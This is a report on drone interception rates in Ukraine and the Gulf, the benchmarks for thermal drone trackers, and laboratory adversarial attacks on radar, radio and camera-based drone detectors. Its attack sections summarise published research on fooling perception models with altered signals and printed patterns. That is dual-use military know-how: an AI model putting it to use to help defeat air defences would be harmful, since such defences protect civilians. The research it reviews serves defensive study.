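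The mass raids still averaged 43 hits a night, compared with about 26 on the other nights, though each used more than five times as many drones. Russia sends such raids together with missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones' main job is to exhaust the defence so that more missiles get through. If so, a mass raid can succeed even when crews stop nearly all its drones, and the drone interception rate is a poor measure of the tactic.

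Rázusová's study covers the longest period and has the most formal method. It counts each of the 907 days with a recorded attack between September 2022 and April 2026 as one event, and divides the events by raid size into four nearly equal groups.

| Raids | Average number launched | Destroyed | Destroyed or failed to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11 | 88% | 90% |
| Medium | 39 | 76% | 85% |
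| Large | 92 | 65% | 84% |
| Massive | 245 | 72% | 88% |

Large raids have lower destruction rates than massive ones, so size alone does not overwhelm the defence. Rázusová suggests that an obviously huge attack triggers wider alerts and a greater effort. In the study's linear fit, each additional 100 drones is associated with a destruction rate about two percentage points lower, but size accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the variation between raids. When the fit also includes the date, the effect of size is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

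The change in counting rules makes the third column less reliable. The raids of 2024 and early 2025, when vanished drones had their own category, were often medium or large, which probably lowers the rates for those two sizes. The last column avoids this problem, and its four figures are within six points of one another. Monthly totals show no clearer effect of volume. In July 2025 Russia launched more drones than in any other month of that year, and Anokhin's hit rate was 11 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in October, when Russia launched 1,000 fewer. May 2026, the record month for launches, had one of the best interception rates of the period.

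These findings don't refute saturation, because a raid in each analysis is everything Russia launched at the whole country in a night or a day. Five hundred drones spread over ten regions and eight hours may never overload a single gun crew. Testing the idea directly would require arrival times at individual places, which the air force does not publish.

#### Many small waves

Russia's newer strike pattern is harder to judge. In late August 2026, according to Meduza, Russia sent three or four jet-powered drones towards Kyiv roughly every half hour, sometimes as many as ten, day and night. On 27 August the city had 13 air-raid alerts totalling 15 hours. Ukraine shot down 88 per cent of drones that day and 79 per cent on 31 August.

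These batches are small, so if they work, it is probably by tiring crews, using up their interceptors or catching them unprepared. But more than half the drones launched at Ukraine over four days around that time were jets, and speed alone might explain the lower rates. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, found a similar combination in July, when the large waves contained fewer drones than before, yet the interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent to 86.8. Welsch mainly blames the Geran-4 and the Banderol, a cheap cross between a drone and a cruise missile, and estimates 160 additional hits, which is the 3.3-point drop applied to July's 4,861 launches. By the same arithmetic, the increase over June was only about 70, because Russia launched fewer drones in July.

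### Iran's campaign in the Gulf

CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) compiled statements from the region's defence ministries and open sources for 1 to 8 March, in the war that began in late February 2026. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, and between 190 and 392 weapons a day from 2 March. Defenders in the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones, 66 per cent of the total, which puts the total at about 2,150 and the first day's share at about 40 per cent.

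CSIS interprets this as a two-phase plan, with a first shock to saturate the defences and then a pace that Iran could sustain. However, American and Israeli strikes had already damaged part of Iran's command structure, and the numbers would look much the same if Iran had wanted to repeat the first day but the damage had prevented it.

The study gives no interception rates, so it can't show whether a larger share of drones got through in the opening wave than in the smaller raids that followed. Its totals also include only drones that somebody detected. If a defence detects 1,000 drones and stops 950, while another 50 fly in without appearing on any sensor, the reported rate is 95 per cent and the true one about 90. In Ukraine, a drone that sensors miss is usually counted afterwards if it explodes in a city, but it may not be if it comes down unseen in an empty field or the sea.

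Kuwait's air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters that week after mistaking them for hostile aircraft. CSIS cites this as an example of how hard it is to keep track of friendly aircraft in crowded skies, but does not attribute the mistake to a person or to software. It is the costliest false positive in any of these campaigns, and interception rates leave it out because they count only enemy weapons.

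### Why a rate falls

The jets are the best-documented cause of the 2026 decline. In October Ukraine stopped 66 per cent of them and 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds, with the same crews and in the same weather. LB.ua quotes the General Staff as blaming the combination of height and speed, which leaves less time to respond. But the jets can't explain the 2025 decline, because Russia used only a few of them that year. Euromaidan Press' *FT: Russia triples drone strike success* reports a Financial Times finding that drones in 2025 were getting through at three times the earlier rate because they flew high and then dived steeply. A soldier told the Kyiv Independent that his heavy machine gun reaches up to about 1,800 metres, so a drone above that height is out of its range however well the crew can track it.

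The effect of weapon shortages on the interception rate is hard to separate from the effect of drone speed. According to Welsch, missile supply became a major problem from March 2025, around the time the rate began to fall. Meduza reported that an unnamed official told The Wall Street Journal that in the summer of 2026 Ukraine had only a few hundred interceptor drones fast enough for the newest jet drones and needed thousands. Moskalenko writes that because of this shortage, fighters and surface-to-air missiles did almost all the intercepting. So the lower rate against jet drones partly reflects how few suitable weapons Ukraine had.

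Weather matters on particular nights. Moskalenko reports that crews believe Russia times launches for fog, rain and low cloud. But weather explains the long-term trend poorly. Although the rate was higher in May 2026 than in the previous winter, it then kept falling through the clear summer months.

Better navigation can lower the rate even if crews shoot just as well. According to Rázusová's data, about a quarter of all drones in 2024 vanished without being shot down, and jamming probably accounts for some of them. Anokhin reports that newer Shaheds carry antennas that resist jamming. The rate drops when drones that would once have strayed off course keep flying.

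Decoys draw fire away from armed drones, which lowers the interception rate against those, but they raise the overall rate if nearly every decoy eventually counts as stopped. If crews stop 80 per cent of armed drones and every decoy counts as stopped, the reported rate is 88 per cent when decoys make up 40 per cent of a raid and 85 per cent when they make up 25 per cent. A shift in the share of decoys of the size that occurred between December 2025 and October 2026 could therefore cut the reported rate by three points even if the defence performed as well as before.

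These statistics cannot show how many drones got through because machine perception failed. Suppose 30 drones get through in one night. Radar never detected ten of them, a classifier labelled ten as birds, and crews had no interceptors left for the last ten. The morning report would list 30 drones not intercepted. If engineers fixed the classifier but the interceptor shortage grew worse, a later report could list 30 again. To separate these causes, analysts would need a record of whether a sensor detected each drone, how long the software tracked it, what label it received and whether anyone fired at it.

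The air force could also make a narrower comparison, on the same nights and against the same type of drone, between interceptors that steer themselves on the final approach and interceptors that a pilot steers throughout. If the self-steering ones failed more often once Shaheds began to turn, that would be evidence against the software. Ukraine may well have these figures, but it would have good reason to keep them from Russia.

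## How learned trackers perform on difficult footage

Benchmarks test the tracking software separately from the rest of the defence, whereas a strike count combines every reason a drone got through. Researchers run the software on recorded video in which people have marked the drone's true position in each frame. Nobody in the recordings was trying to fool the software, so the scores reflect how hard tracking is without deliberate evasion.

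Most of these tests use single-object tracking. The software receives a video with a box drawn around the drone in the first frame. In every later frame, it has to draw a box around the same drone or report that the drone is gone. This is easier than tracking in the field, where the drone has to be found first.

### State accuracy

Trackers are usually measured on drone footage by state accuracy, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define frame by frame in *UAUTrack*, a paper on a tracker of that name. If the drone is visible, the tracker's score is the overlap between its box and the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If the drone is absent, the tracker scores 1 for reporting nothing and 0 for drawing a box. State accuracy is the average score over all frames.

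Suppose the drone is visible in six of a clip's ten frames, and the tracker's box overlaps the true one by 0.5 each time, which earns 3 points. The tracker correctly reports the drone absent in two of the other four frames, which earns 2 more. The state accuracy is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. A tracker that drew the same six boxes but never reported an absence would score 0.3.

A small error reduces overlap much more when the target is tiny. If the tracker's box is the right size but two pixels too far right and two too low, the overlap is 0.85 for a target 50 pixels square and 0.34 for one seven pixels square. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) illustrates this with a detector that performed badly on tiny drones. It put the centre of its box within 20 pixels of the drone's centre in 21.9 per cent of frames, but reached an overlap of 0.5 in only 1.2 per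 cent. The paper attributes this gap mostly to boxes of the wrong size. Size can explain only part of it, because even a box of the right size would miss a drone seven pixels wide if its centre were 20 pixels away.

### From Anti-UAV410 to CST Anti-UAV

For several years the main thermal test was Anti-UAV410 (2023), a set of 410 video sequences. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CST Anti-UAV*, thought its backgrounds too clean and its drones too large. They spent a year recording harder footage from rotating platforms and from drones with infrared cameras, in summer, autumn and winter, by day and night, and sometimes in fog. The result is 220 sequences, which average 45 seconds each and contain more than 240,000 boxes, all drawn by hand. The two sets differ most in the size of the drones:

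| Diagonal of the box | Anti-UAV410 | CST Anti-UAV |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 pixels | 17,071 (4%) | 78,224 (32%) |
| 10 to 30 pixels | 126,649 (29%) | 155,202 (63%) |
| 30 to 50 pixels | 97,942 (22%) | 11,208 (5%) |
| Over 50 pixels | 196,735 (45%) | 837 (0.3%) |

The smallest bounding boxes matter for early warning. If each pixel of a camera covered a square metre at five kilometres, a drone three metres across would span three pixels at that distance and would not span ten until it was 1.5 kilometres away. At 50 metres a second, it would reach the camera 30 seconds later.

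Xie and colleagues retrained 20 trackers on each set and tested them on sequences held back from the same set. The best score on Anti-UAV410 was 67.69 per cent, from SiamDT. The best on CST Anti-UAV was 35.92 per cent, from GlobalTrack, followed by SiamDT at 35.84, and the others scored between 22 and 30. Unsuitable training footage accounts for little of the drop, since GlobalTrack scored 30.96 per cent on CST Anti-UAV even when trained only on Anti-UAV410.

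The 36 per cent figure is evidence that a good score on one collection of video is a poor guide to performance on another. It is not an estimate of how trackers do on an ordinary night, because the new set's scenes were chosen for their difficulty.

### Six difficulties

A single expert marked which of six difficulties appeared in each frame of the new footage. One person labels more consistently than several, but any quirk in that person's judgement affects all the labels. The table gives scores for GlobalTrack, which searches the whole picture, and MixFormerV2, which, like most of the trackers, searches only near the drone's last known position.

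| Difficulty | What happens | GlobalTrack | MixFormerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Something hides all or part of the drone | 44.5% | 33.8% |
| Out of view | The drone leaves the picture | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| Scale variation | The box grows to more than 1.5 times its first size, or shrinks below two thirds | 37.6% | 29.0% |
| Thermal crossover | The drone is about as warm as its surroundings | 26.6% | 22.1% |
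| Dynamic background clutter | The background around the drone changes | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Complex dynamic background | Several other objects are moving, such as people or cars | 27.0% | 19.8% |
| All frames | | 35.9% | 29.4% |

In thermal crossover, a drone passes in front of a wall or hillside at the same temperature and may fade from a thermal camera's image while in plain sight. A colour camera could still record its paint or outline, but a thermal image has little colour or texture to distinguish the drone once the temperature contrast is gone.

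More than three of the six difficulties occur in 184 of the 220 sequences, so the low score for thermal crossover probably also reflects small drones and moving backgrounds. MixFormerV2 scored higher on occlusion than on the other five. A hidden drone tends to reappear close to where it vanished, which makes it easier to find again than one that has left the picture.

#### Searching the whole picture

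GlobalTrack and SiamDT, the two trackers that search the whole frame, led on both sets by a clear margin. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drones that vanish and reappear elsewhere. A tracker that searches only near a drone's last position will miss it if it returns at the opposite edge.

The out-of-view scores seem to support this, but on frames without a drone, state accuracy gives credit only for reporting that the drone is absent. A program that always answered "no drone" would score 100 per cent on such frames. The gap between 65.8 and 14.5 per cent therefore mainly shows that MixFormerV2 kept drawing boxes after the drone had gone. PrDiMP, which estimates a probability for each possible position, scored 57.3 per cent on these frames but did not lead overall.

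For a weapon, a tracker that confidently marks the wrong object, such as a warm chimney, may be worse than one that reports losing the target. A reported loss lets the system request a new position from the radar, which it has no reason to do while the tracker's confidence is high.

*FocusTrack* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) explains more clearly why local search fails. A local tracker searches a square around the drone's last position, with sides a fixed multiple of the drone's size. With a multiple of four and a drone ten pixels wide, the square is 40 pixels across, so a jump of more than about 20 pixels takes the drone's centre outside it. In one sequence, the camera jerked and the drone went from the middle of the picture in frame 429 to the left edge in frame 430, though the drone itself need not have done anything unusual.

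When Wang and colleagues widened the side of the search square from four to six times the drone's size, an existing tracker's success score, which is close to its average overlap, rose from 53.7 to 59.8 per cent. At seven times, the score fell. The tracker shrinks every square to the same input size, so a wider square includes more background and makes the drone smaller in the input. The drone filled a sixteenth of the input at four times its size, but only a forty-ninth at seven.

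The same effect probably explains why the trackers that search the whole picture, which were best at recovering a lost drone, were poor at following a distant one. On targets with a diagonal of ten pixels or less, GlobalTrack scored 15.8 per cent and SiamDT 15.0, while PrDiMP scored 28.2.

### What newer trackers have improved

Wang and colleagues' tracker, FocusTrack, changes the size of its search area as needed. It estimates the probability that the drone is still inside the square it is searching. If that probability and the confidence of its best match are both low, it widens the square a step at a time, then shrinks it once it has found the drone. In one test clip, it widened the search because thermal crossover had hidden a drone that was still there, and it recovered when the contrast returned.

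UAUTrack also searches locally but receives a short written prompt, such as "track a tiny drone", along with the picture. *MemLoTrack* adds a memory of selected earlier frames. The table compares these three with the two older whole-picture trackers on Anti-UAV410:

| Tracker | Where it searches | State accuracy | Frames per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamDT | Whole picture | 68.2% | 8 | Ren and colleagues |
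| GlobalTrack | Whole picture | 66.3% | 9 | Ren and colleagues |
| UAUTrack | Near the last position | 66.3% | 45 | Ren and colleagues |
| MemLoTrack | Near the last position | 64.0% | 153 | *MemLoTrack* |
| FocusTrack | Near the last position, wider after a loss | 63.9% | 44 | Wang and colleagues |

The newer trackers are much faster than SiamDT but no more accurate. The speeds were measured on different graphics cards, so only the large differences mean much. Small differences in accuracy also mean little, because the same tracker's score varies between tests. SiamDT scored 67.69 per cent in Xie and colleagues' test and 68.2 in this one, and another tracker, OSTrack, scored 52.5 in one and 54.7 in the other. MemLoTrack's lead of a tenth of a point over FocusTrack is well within that variation.

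A tracker's processing speed matters in a weapon, although state accuracy doesn't measure it. A drone flying at 50 metres a second moves about six metres between frames if the tracker processes eight frames a second, but only about one metre at 45 frames a second. An interceptor drone probably carries a weaker computer than a laboratory uses, so a slow tracker would run even more slowly on board.

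*StrongSiamTracker* (Cui, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of search, switching between detection across the whole picture and tracking near the drone's last position. When tracking fails, it estimates where the drone has gone with a Kalman filter, a form of the predict-and-correct loop that radar trackers use. Ding and colleagues put its tracking accuracy on Anti-UAV410 at 66.7 per cent, the best among methods that don't need a box drawn around the drone in the first frame. In *Tracking Tiny Drones against Clutter*, Zhang (2025) uses the drone's movement to separate its faint image from the background, and reports better results than rival trackers on the same dataset.

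Anti-UAV410 is the easier of the two thermal tests, so these scores don't show that the newer methods would close the gap Xie and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested UAUTrack on three sets of footage, but not on CST Anti-UAV.

### Finding the drone without a first box

The most recent results on the harder footage concern detection, which single-object tracking skips. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, a German Aerospace Center study, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, on CST Anti-UAV. Each version had to find the drone from scratch in every frame.

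The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 41.9 per cent of them, and 36.7 per cent of its detections were false. The version the team studied most closely missed 53.7 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its detections were false. The team used the same confidence threshold for both, and the first version reported drones more readily, so the difference is the usual trade-off between missed drones and false alarms.

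Thermal crossover made the largest difference of the difficulties they examined. The closely studied detector missed 37.7 per cent of drones without it and 65.3 per cent with it. Thermal crossover affected more than half of the drones marked in the footage. The detector also missed small drones more often, failing to find 70.5 per cent of those whose boxes covered less than 64 square pixels, compared with 34.3 per cent of those whose boxes covered 256 to 1,024.

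The background mattered at least as much:

| Background | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water | 11.9% |
| Sky | 22.2% |
| Mountains | 51.1% |
| Jungle | 58.2% |
| Buildings | 64.3% |
| Urban areas | 67.8% |

Ukrainian commanders have described Shaheds flying lower so as not to stand out against the sky when the interceptor Merops attacked from below. The detector missed three times as many drones in urban scenes as in sky scenes, so avoiding a sky background could plausibly help even an attacker who knows nothing about the software. But the scenes also differed in other ways, such as the drones' size, and Merops may use quite different software.

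The share of drones a detector misses in single frames can differ from the share it misses over a whole flight. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because the same drone stays in front of the same buildings for many frames. The detector might therefore find one drone almost at once and miss another for its whole approach. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 53.7 per cent of the time would miss ten frames in a row only about once in 500 attempts.

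Some errors came from the camera and the recording. Text printed on the picture, such as the time or a temperature scale, sometimes covered the drone, and the detector sometimes marked the letters as drones. In one recording from another set, the camera's automatic contrast control changed the brightness of the whole picture, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. On CST Anti-UAV, the detector sometimes marked a passing aircraft as a drone while missing the real drone.

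The detector's performance also depended on how its training images displayed heat. After training on the greyscale images in CST Anti-UAV, it missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in a dataset that shows temperature in false colours. That dataset also has different scenes and camera positions, so the colours may not be the only cause.

Lenhard and colleagues found a flaw in the CST Anti-UAV dataset that also affects tracking. Export rules limit many thermal cameras to fewer than nine images a second, and some of the dataset's video repeats images to reach 25 frames a second. In these clips the drone appears to stay still for two or three frames and then jump. Trackers can follow it easily through the repeated frames, but the jumps are harder to follow than the motion a faster camera would record. The dataset also has fewer different images than its 240,000 frames, because some are repeats.

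### When the camera is flying too

Most drone footage does not reproduce the motion of an interceptor's camera, which moves as fast as its target. For *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly ten hours of footage, comprising 1,810 videos in which one drone films another. The targets include fixed-wing drones, helicopters and small racing-style drones. In 1,018 of the videos, the target at some point moves farther than its own size.

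Zhang and colleagues tested 50 trackers on this footage and found large gaps between what they could do and what a real pursuit would need. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a tracker that scored 46.4 per cent, the highest in its comparison, against 44.0 for the previous best. These are success scores, based on overlap alone, so they are not comparable with the state accuracy figures above. On the same measure, the new tracker scored 67.3 and 66.4 per cent on two sets of footage filmed from the ground. The drop of about 20 points is a rough measure of how much harder tracking becomes when both aircraft move.

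The tracker, SATATrack, uses a written description of the target to select what to keep in its memory of earlier frames. A tracker that relies on appearance alone may drift, meaning that it stores part of the background as the drone in one blurred frame and then matches the next frame against that mistake. Qiao and colleagues show an earlier design's response spreading from the drone to similar-looking objects over eight consecutive frames. The written description helps to limit this error because it does not change from frame to frame.

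SATATrack still fails in four situations, according to Qiao and colleagues:

- The drone leaves the picture for a long time or returns from an unexpected direction, by which point the stored position and appearance may be out of date. The success score on videos where the drone leaves the picture was 35.1 per cent.
- Another drone, or a structure that resembles one, produces a response as strong as the target's. The resulting box looks plausible and is wrong.
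- Severe blur removes the drone's edges, which the software needs both to recognise it and to size the box. Videos with blur scored 39.9 per cent.
- The drone covers only a few pixels, so a very small error ruins the overlap. These videos scored 31.7 per cent, the lowest of the six conditions reported.

For the first failure, they suggest a longer memory and a separate module that searches for the drone again after the tracker loses it. GlobalTrack already does something close to this by searching every frame in full, which makes it slower. For tiny and blurred targets, they suggest sharpening the image with software, but they note that their present method cannot recover detail lost to blur or distance.

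### What a score says about an interception

Most drones in these recordings are small civilian models. A Shahed is larger and has a hotter engine, so it should be easier to track at the same distance, but a defence needs to track it from much further away. Jet-powered drones cross the picture faster. Trackers could therefore do better or worse on attack drones than these scores suggest, and the published tests don't show which.

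The tests also follow one drone at a time. In a mass raid, the software has to track many drones at once without mixing up any that cross paths. A benchmark with a single marked target cannot measure how often it mixes them up.

Even on suitable footage, state accuracy would not show how many drones would be stopped. Suppose a clip has 1,000 frames and the drone is always visible. One tracker follows it with an overlap of 0.8 for the first 450 frames and then loses it permanently. Another finds nothing for 550 frames and then follows it with the same overlap to the end. Both score 36 per cent, almost exactly the best result on CST Anti-UAV, but only the second could guide an interceptor to the target. Tracking also gets somewhat easier as an interceptor approaches, because the drone grows in the picture and soon leaves the size range in which trackers do worst. To steer, the interceptor mainly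 needs the centre of the box, while much of the score depends on the edges.

Trackers have an advantage on recorded video that they would not have in a real pursuit. Whoever filmed the drone usually kept the camera pointed towards it, so after a tracker loses the drone, the next frames often still contain it. An interceptor that steers by its own tracker turns towards whatever the tracker has locked on to. If that is a rooftop, the drone may never come back into view.

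## Laboratory attacks on learned perception

Researchers who stage laboratory attacks try to fool the software, unlike the people who recorded the benchmark footage. They alter the input to a trained model and measure how often the model then fails.

### Why trained models fail on altered inputs

A network learns to use any feature that predicts the right label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. If most of the drones in a training set appear against clear sky, a plain background predicts "drone" nearly as well as wings do, and the network will probably rely on both. It will also score well on test images from the same collection, because the background predicts the label there too. An opponent can then make it fail by changing only the background.

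Other features are too faint for a person to notice and matter only in large numbers. A simple classifier might add up evidence from 10,000 pixels, where a barely visible change to any one pixel moves the total up or down by one unit. Random noise pushes the total up at some pixels and down at others, so most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about √10,000, or 100 units. An opponent who knows which way each pixel counts can make every change push in the same direction and shift the total by 10,000 units. To a person, the picture looks much the same in both cases. Real networks do more than add, but this is roughly why they can tolerate random noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

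In radar, the best example involves micro-Doppler, the changes that an object's moving parts cause in its echo. A drone's body shifts the echo's frequency according to its speed. Each propeller blade adds a shift that varies as the blade swings towards the radar and away. A propeller 60 centimetres across that turns 100 times a second has tips moving at about 190 metres a second. Seen from the side at 10 gigahertz, those tips spread the echo by up to 12,600 hertz either side of the body's shift. A bird's wings produce a slower and narrower pattern. According to Dong and colleagues, neural networks using micro-Doppler now dominate radar classification of drones.

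Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, examined two networks of this kind using 1,752 recordings of people, not drones, each doing one of six things, such as walking, falling or picking up an object. When the team took a recording of someone picking up an object and shifted all its speeds away from zero, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. They had apparently learned to recognise walking more by overall speed than by limb movement, so they might fail to recognise someone walking on a treadmill. They were also more confident when the shift went in one direction, perhaps because people in the recordings more often walked away from the radar than towards it. A drone classifier could learn a similar shortcut if most of its training drones flew towards the radar, though the study did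 not test this.

### Time shifts and deliberate changes

The start time of a recording has little bearing on what the person in it is doing. The team moved the start by up to 20 steps of about four milliseconds each (eight in some longer recordings) and kept the worst result for each recording. Accuracy fell from 86 to 76 per cent for the larger network and from 89 to 77 per cent for the smaller one. This failure can occur without an opponent, since a radar rarely starts recording at the same point in a movement.

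The team then used full access to each network to find small changes to the recordings that would cause errors. Both networks mislabelled every altered recording, whereas random guessing among the six activities would have been right about one time in six.

One remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and give the network the correct labels. Another is to change the network's input, which usually shows which speeds are present at each moment. The team also tried a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs but not when. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the larger and smaller networks labelled correctly.

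| Input and training | Unaltered (larger / smaller) | Worst time shift | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual input, ordinary training | 86 / 89 | 76 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| Usual input, adversarial training | 79 / 84 | 58 / 78 | 20 / 40 |
| Usual input, training on adversarial examples and time shifts | 90 / 84 | 81 / 74 | 32 / 35 |
| Cadence-velocity diagram, ordinary training | 88 / 85 | 85 / 86 | 58 / 27 |
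| Cadence-velocity diagram, adversarial training | 87 / 87 | 83 / 86 | 81 / 80 |

With the usual input, adversarial training helped only partly, somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings, and made the larger network much worse at handling time shifts. Switching the input to the new diagram helped even without adversarial training. Using both raised accuracy on adversarial examples from zero to about 80 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered recordings. The new diagram probably helped because it leaves out exact timing, which many of the fragile features depended on.

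The team tested only one method of attack and capped the size of the changes. They altered the processed recordings on a computer, and nobody moved differently in front of a radar. A different kind of attack, or one that allowed larger changes, might do better against the improved networks.

### What the attacker knows

The team needed full knowledge of each network, including its internal numbers, to find those changes, which researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model, so they usually train a substitute that does the same job and find changes that fool it. If those changes also fool the real model, researchers say the attack transfers.

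Adversarial examples devised for one network can also fool another. Czerkawski and colleagues follow a widely used explanation, that such examples exploit features of the training recordings, so networks trained on similar recordings tend to share weaknesses. In their own test, examples devised for one network cut the other's accuracy to about 40 per cent, less than half its normal level. Both networks had learned from exactly the same recordings, which favoured the attacker, whereas a real opponent would have to guess what the defender trained on. With the cadence-velocity diagram, transferred examples did little harm, and accuracy stayed at 77 per cent or above.

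A defender at war, however, cannot count on keeping its network secret. If an interceptor drone comes down intact behind enemy lines, an opponent able to extract the network on board would have nearly full knowledge of it. The published experiments don't show how often this happens.

### An attack on a drone detector's radio receiver

The experiments on radar recordings were digital attacks, which change the data after a sensor has recorded it. To do this in practice, an attacker would need to get into the defender's computer. A physical attack changes something in the world that an ordinary sensor then records, so it has to work despite distance, changing angles, weather and sensor noise.

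Only one of the experiments described here physically attacked a sensor designed to find drones. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) studied systems that turn radio signals into an image and use an image-recognition network to find a drone's transmissions in it. They added a weak signal to a small consumer drone's transmissions and tested five networks.

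In the digital version, the team scored each network by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed drones and false alarms. Without an attack, the five networks scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the drone. When the attackers had full knowledge of the network, the attack cut the score to 0.08 or less. When they had never worked with that design of network, scores fell only to between 0.33 and 0.64. Random noise had almost no effect.

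For the physical version of the attack, the team devised the signal on substitutes for all five network designs, then transmitted it through the air. Without the attack, no network missed more than 10 per cent of the drone's signals. With it, the networks missed at least 99 per cent in 11 of 15 combinations of network and distance, and 71.5 per cent in the combination where the attack was least successful. The networks still found most signals from other drones.

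The drones were in an office, switched on but not flying, three to seven metres from the receiver. The targeted drone kept to one channel that the attackers knew. A defence needs to detect drones hundreds or thousands of times further away, where signals are weaker and more of them overlap. The result doesn't apply to attack drones that transmit nothing, but it could matter for the newer Gerans that carry radios. Gazit and colleagues suggest two defences, adversarial training and a separate check for unusual signals. The second looks promising because the attacker's extra signal gives the receiver something more to detect.

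### How much of a printed pattern's effect survives

Most physical attacks on cameras use a printed pattern. Three studies published in 2026 tested such patterns on vehicles seen from above, and their results differ on how much of the effect remains in the physical world.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a pattern on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older one called YOLOv3. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present by 86 per cent and the roof pattern by 73 per cent. Random patterns in the same places reduced it by 21 and 29 per cent respectively, so part of the effect came from covering something up.

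Once printed, the roof pattern worked better than the strips, reversing the earlier order. In footage from about 40 metres up, the roof pattern cut average confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent on one car and 25 per cent on another. Woo and Lee think the strips did worse because they must line up with the car, so small errors in placement or angle weaken them, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. In drone footage from about 60 metres, the roof pattern's effect ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. The results cover only three cars and may not be new measurements, since their caption cites an experiment that Du and colleagues published in 2022. Woo and Lee suggest defending against these attacks by looking for odd patches on vehicles and checking whether detections stay consistent from frame to frame.

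#### Separating the pattern from the object

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, included the practical limits in their simulation from the start. Their patterns had to use colours a particular printer could reproduce, fit on a flat panel and survive the loss of detail at altitude. In one matched test on a network that labels each pixel as vehicle or background, a pattern without these limits succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time, and one with all of them succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time.

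A printed pattern also has to work in every picture. The team fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 images, and all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable pattern, meant to work for every vehicle, height and position, succeeded on only 10 of the same images. Digital attacks tailored to each image are therefore weak evidence of what a sticker could do.

The team also compared every pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. For the four detectors that draw boxes around vehicles, the ordinary decal alone produced between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. The pattern itself never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Studies that omit this comparison probably overstate the pattern's effect, because some of it comes from covering part of the vehicle.

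The team then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight at altitude. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If each photograph were an independent trial, a true success rate above 13.3 per cent would be unlikely to produce that result. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether printing reduced the success rate. The evidence was probably weaker still, because the 21 photographs came from only seven poses. Counting each pose once raises the 13.3 per cent limit to about 35 per cent.

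#### A defence for small training sets

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for teams with few labelled images, as is common when they need to recognise a new type of drone. They trained a car detector on 780 images from a camera above a street. For part of the training, they blacked out everything except the cars and covered the middle of each car with random colours, so the network had to learn from the rest of the car.

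The table compares this method with ordinary training. The figures are the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Systems usually report a car when the confidence is above 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital pattern, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital pattern, attacker with full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.62 |
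| Printed pattern, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| No pattern, blurred by motion | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Printed pattern, blurred by motion | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The defence reduced performance only slightly on clear pictures but greatly on blurred ones, which matters for a camera on a moving interceptor. The team also tested variations of an attack by an opponent who knew the defence. The most successful lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

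Printing hardly weakened the pattern here. Ordinary training gave 0.36 in the digital test and 0.38 with the printed version. This appears to contradict the die-cast experiment, but the two used different detectors, patterns and scenes. The size of the pattern in the picture may explain part of the difference. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, attacks seen from nearly overhead succeeded 69 per cent of the time at 19 to 30 metres and under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres, because the pattern looked more blurred to the camera from higher up.

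### Attacks on cameras that follow a target

Other researchers have attacked drones that follow a person by camera. These drones keep their distance by holding the tracker's box around the person at a constant size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a printed pattern to make the box shrink, so the drone flew too close. One of the team's patterns worked on three consumer drones in some of the flights, but the others did not, and patterns devised for one research tracker seldom worked well on another.

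In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. This made the picture move unexpectedly, and the tracker switched to another object or lost its target in 94 per cent of simulated trials and eight of ten real flights, though the researchers had attached the sound source to the drone for the flights.

An interceptor may use a similar tracker. It is meant to reach its target, so a box that shrank onto one part of an attack drone would probably still guide it there, but a box that switched to another object would make it miss. Li and colleagues suggest checking the movement in the picture against the movement measured by the stabiliser's sensors, although a capable attacker might fool that check too.

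### What carries over to counter-drone defence

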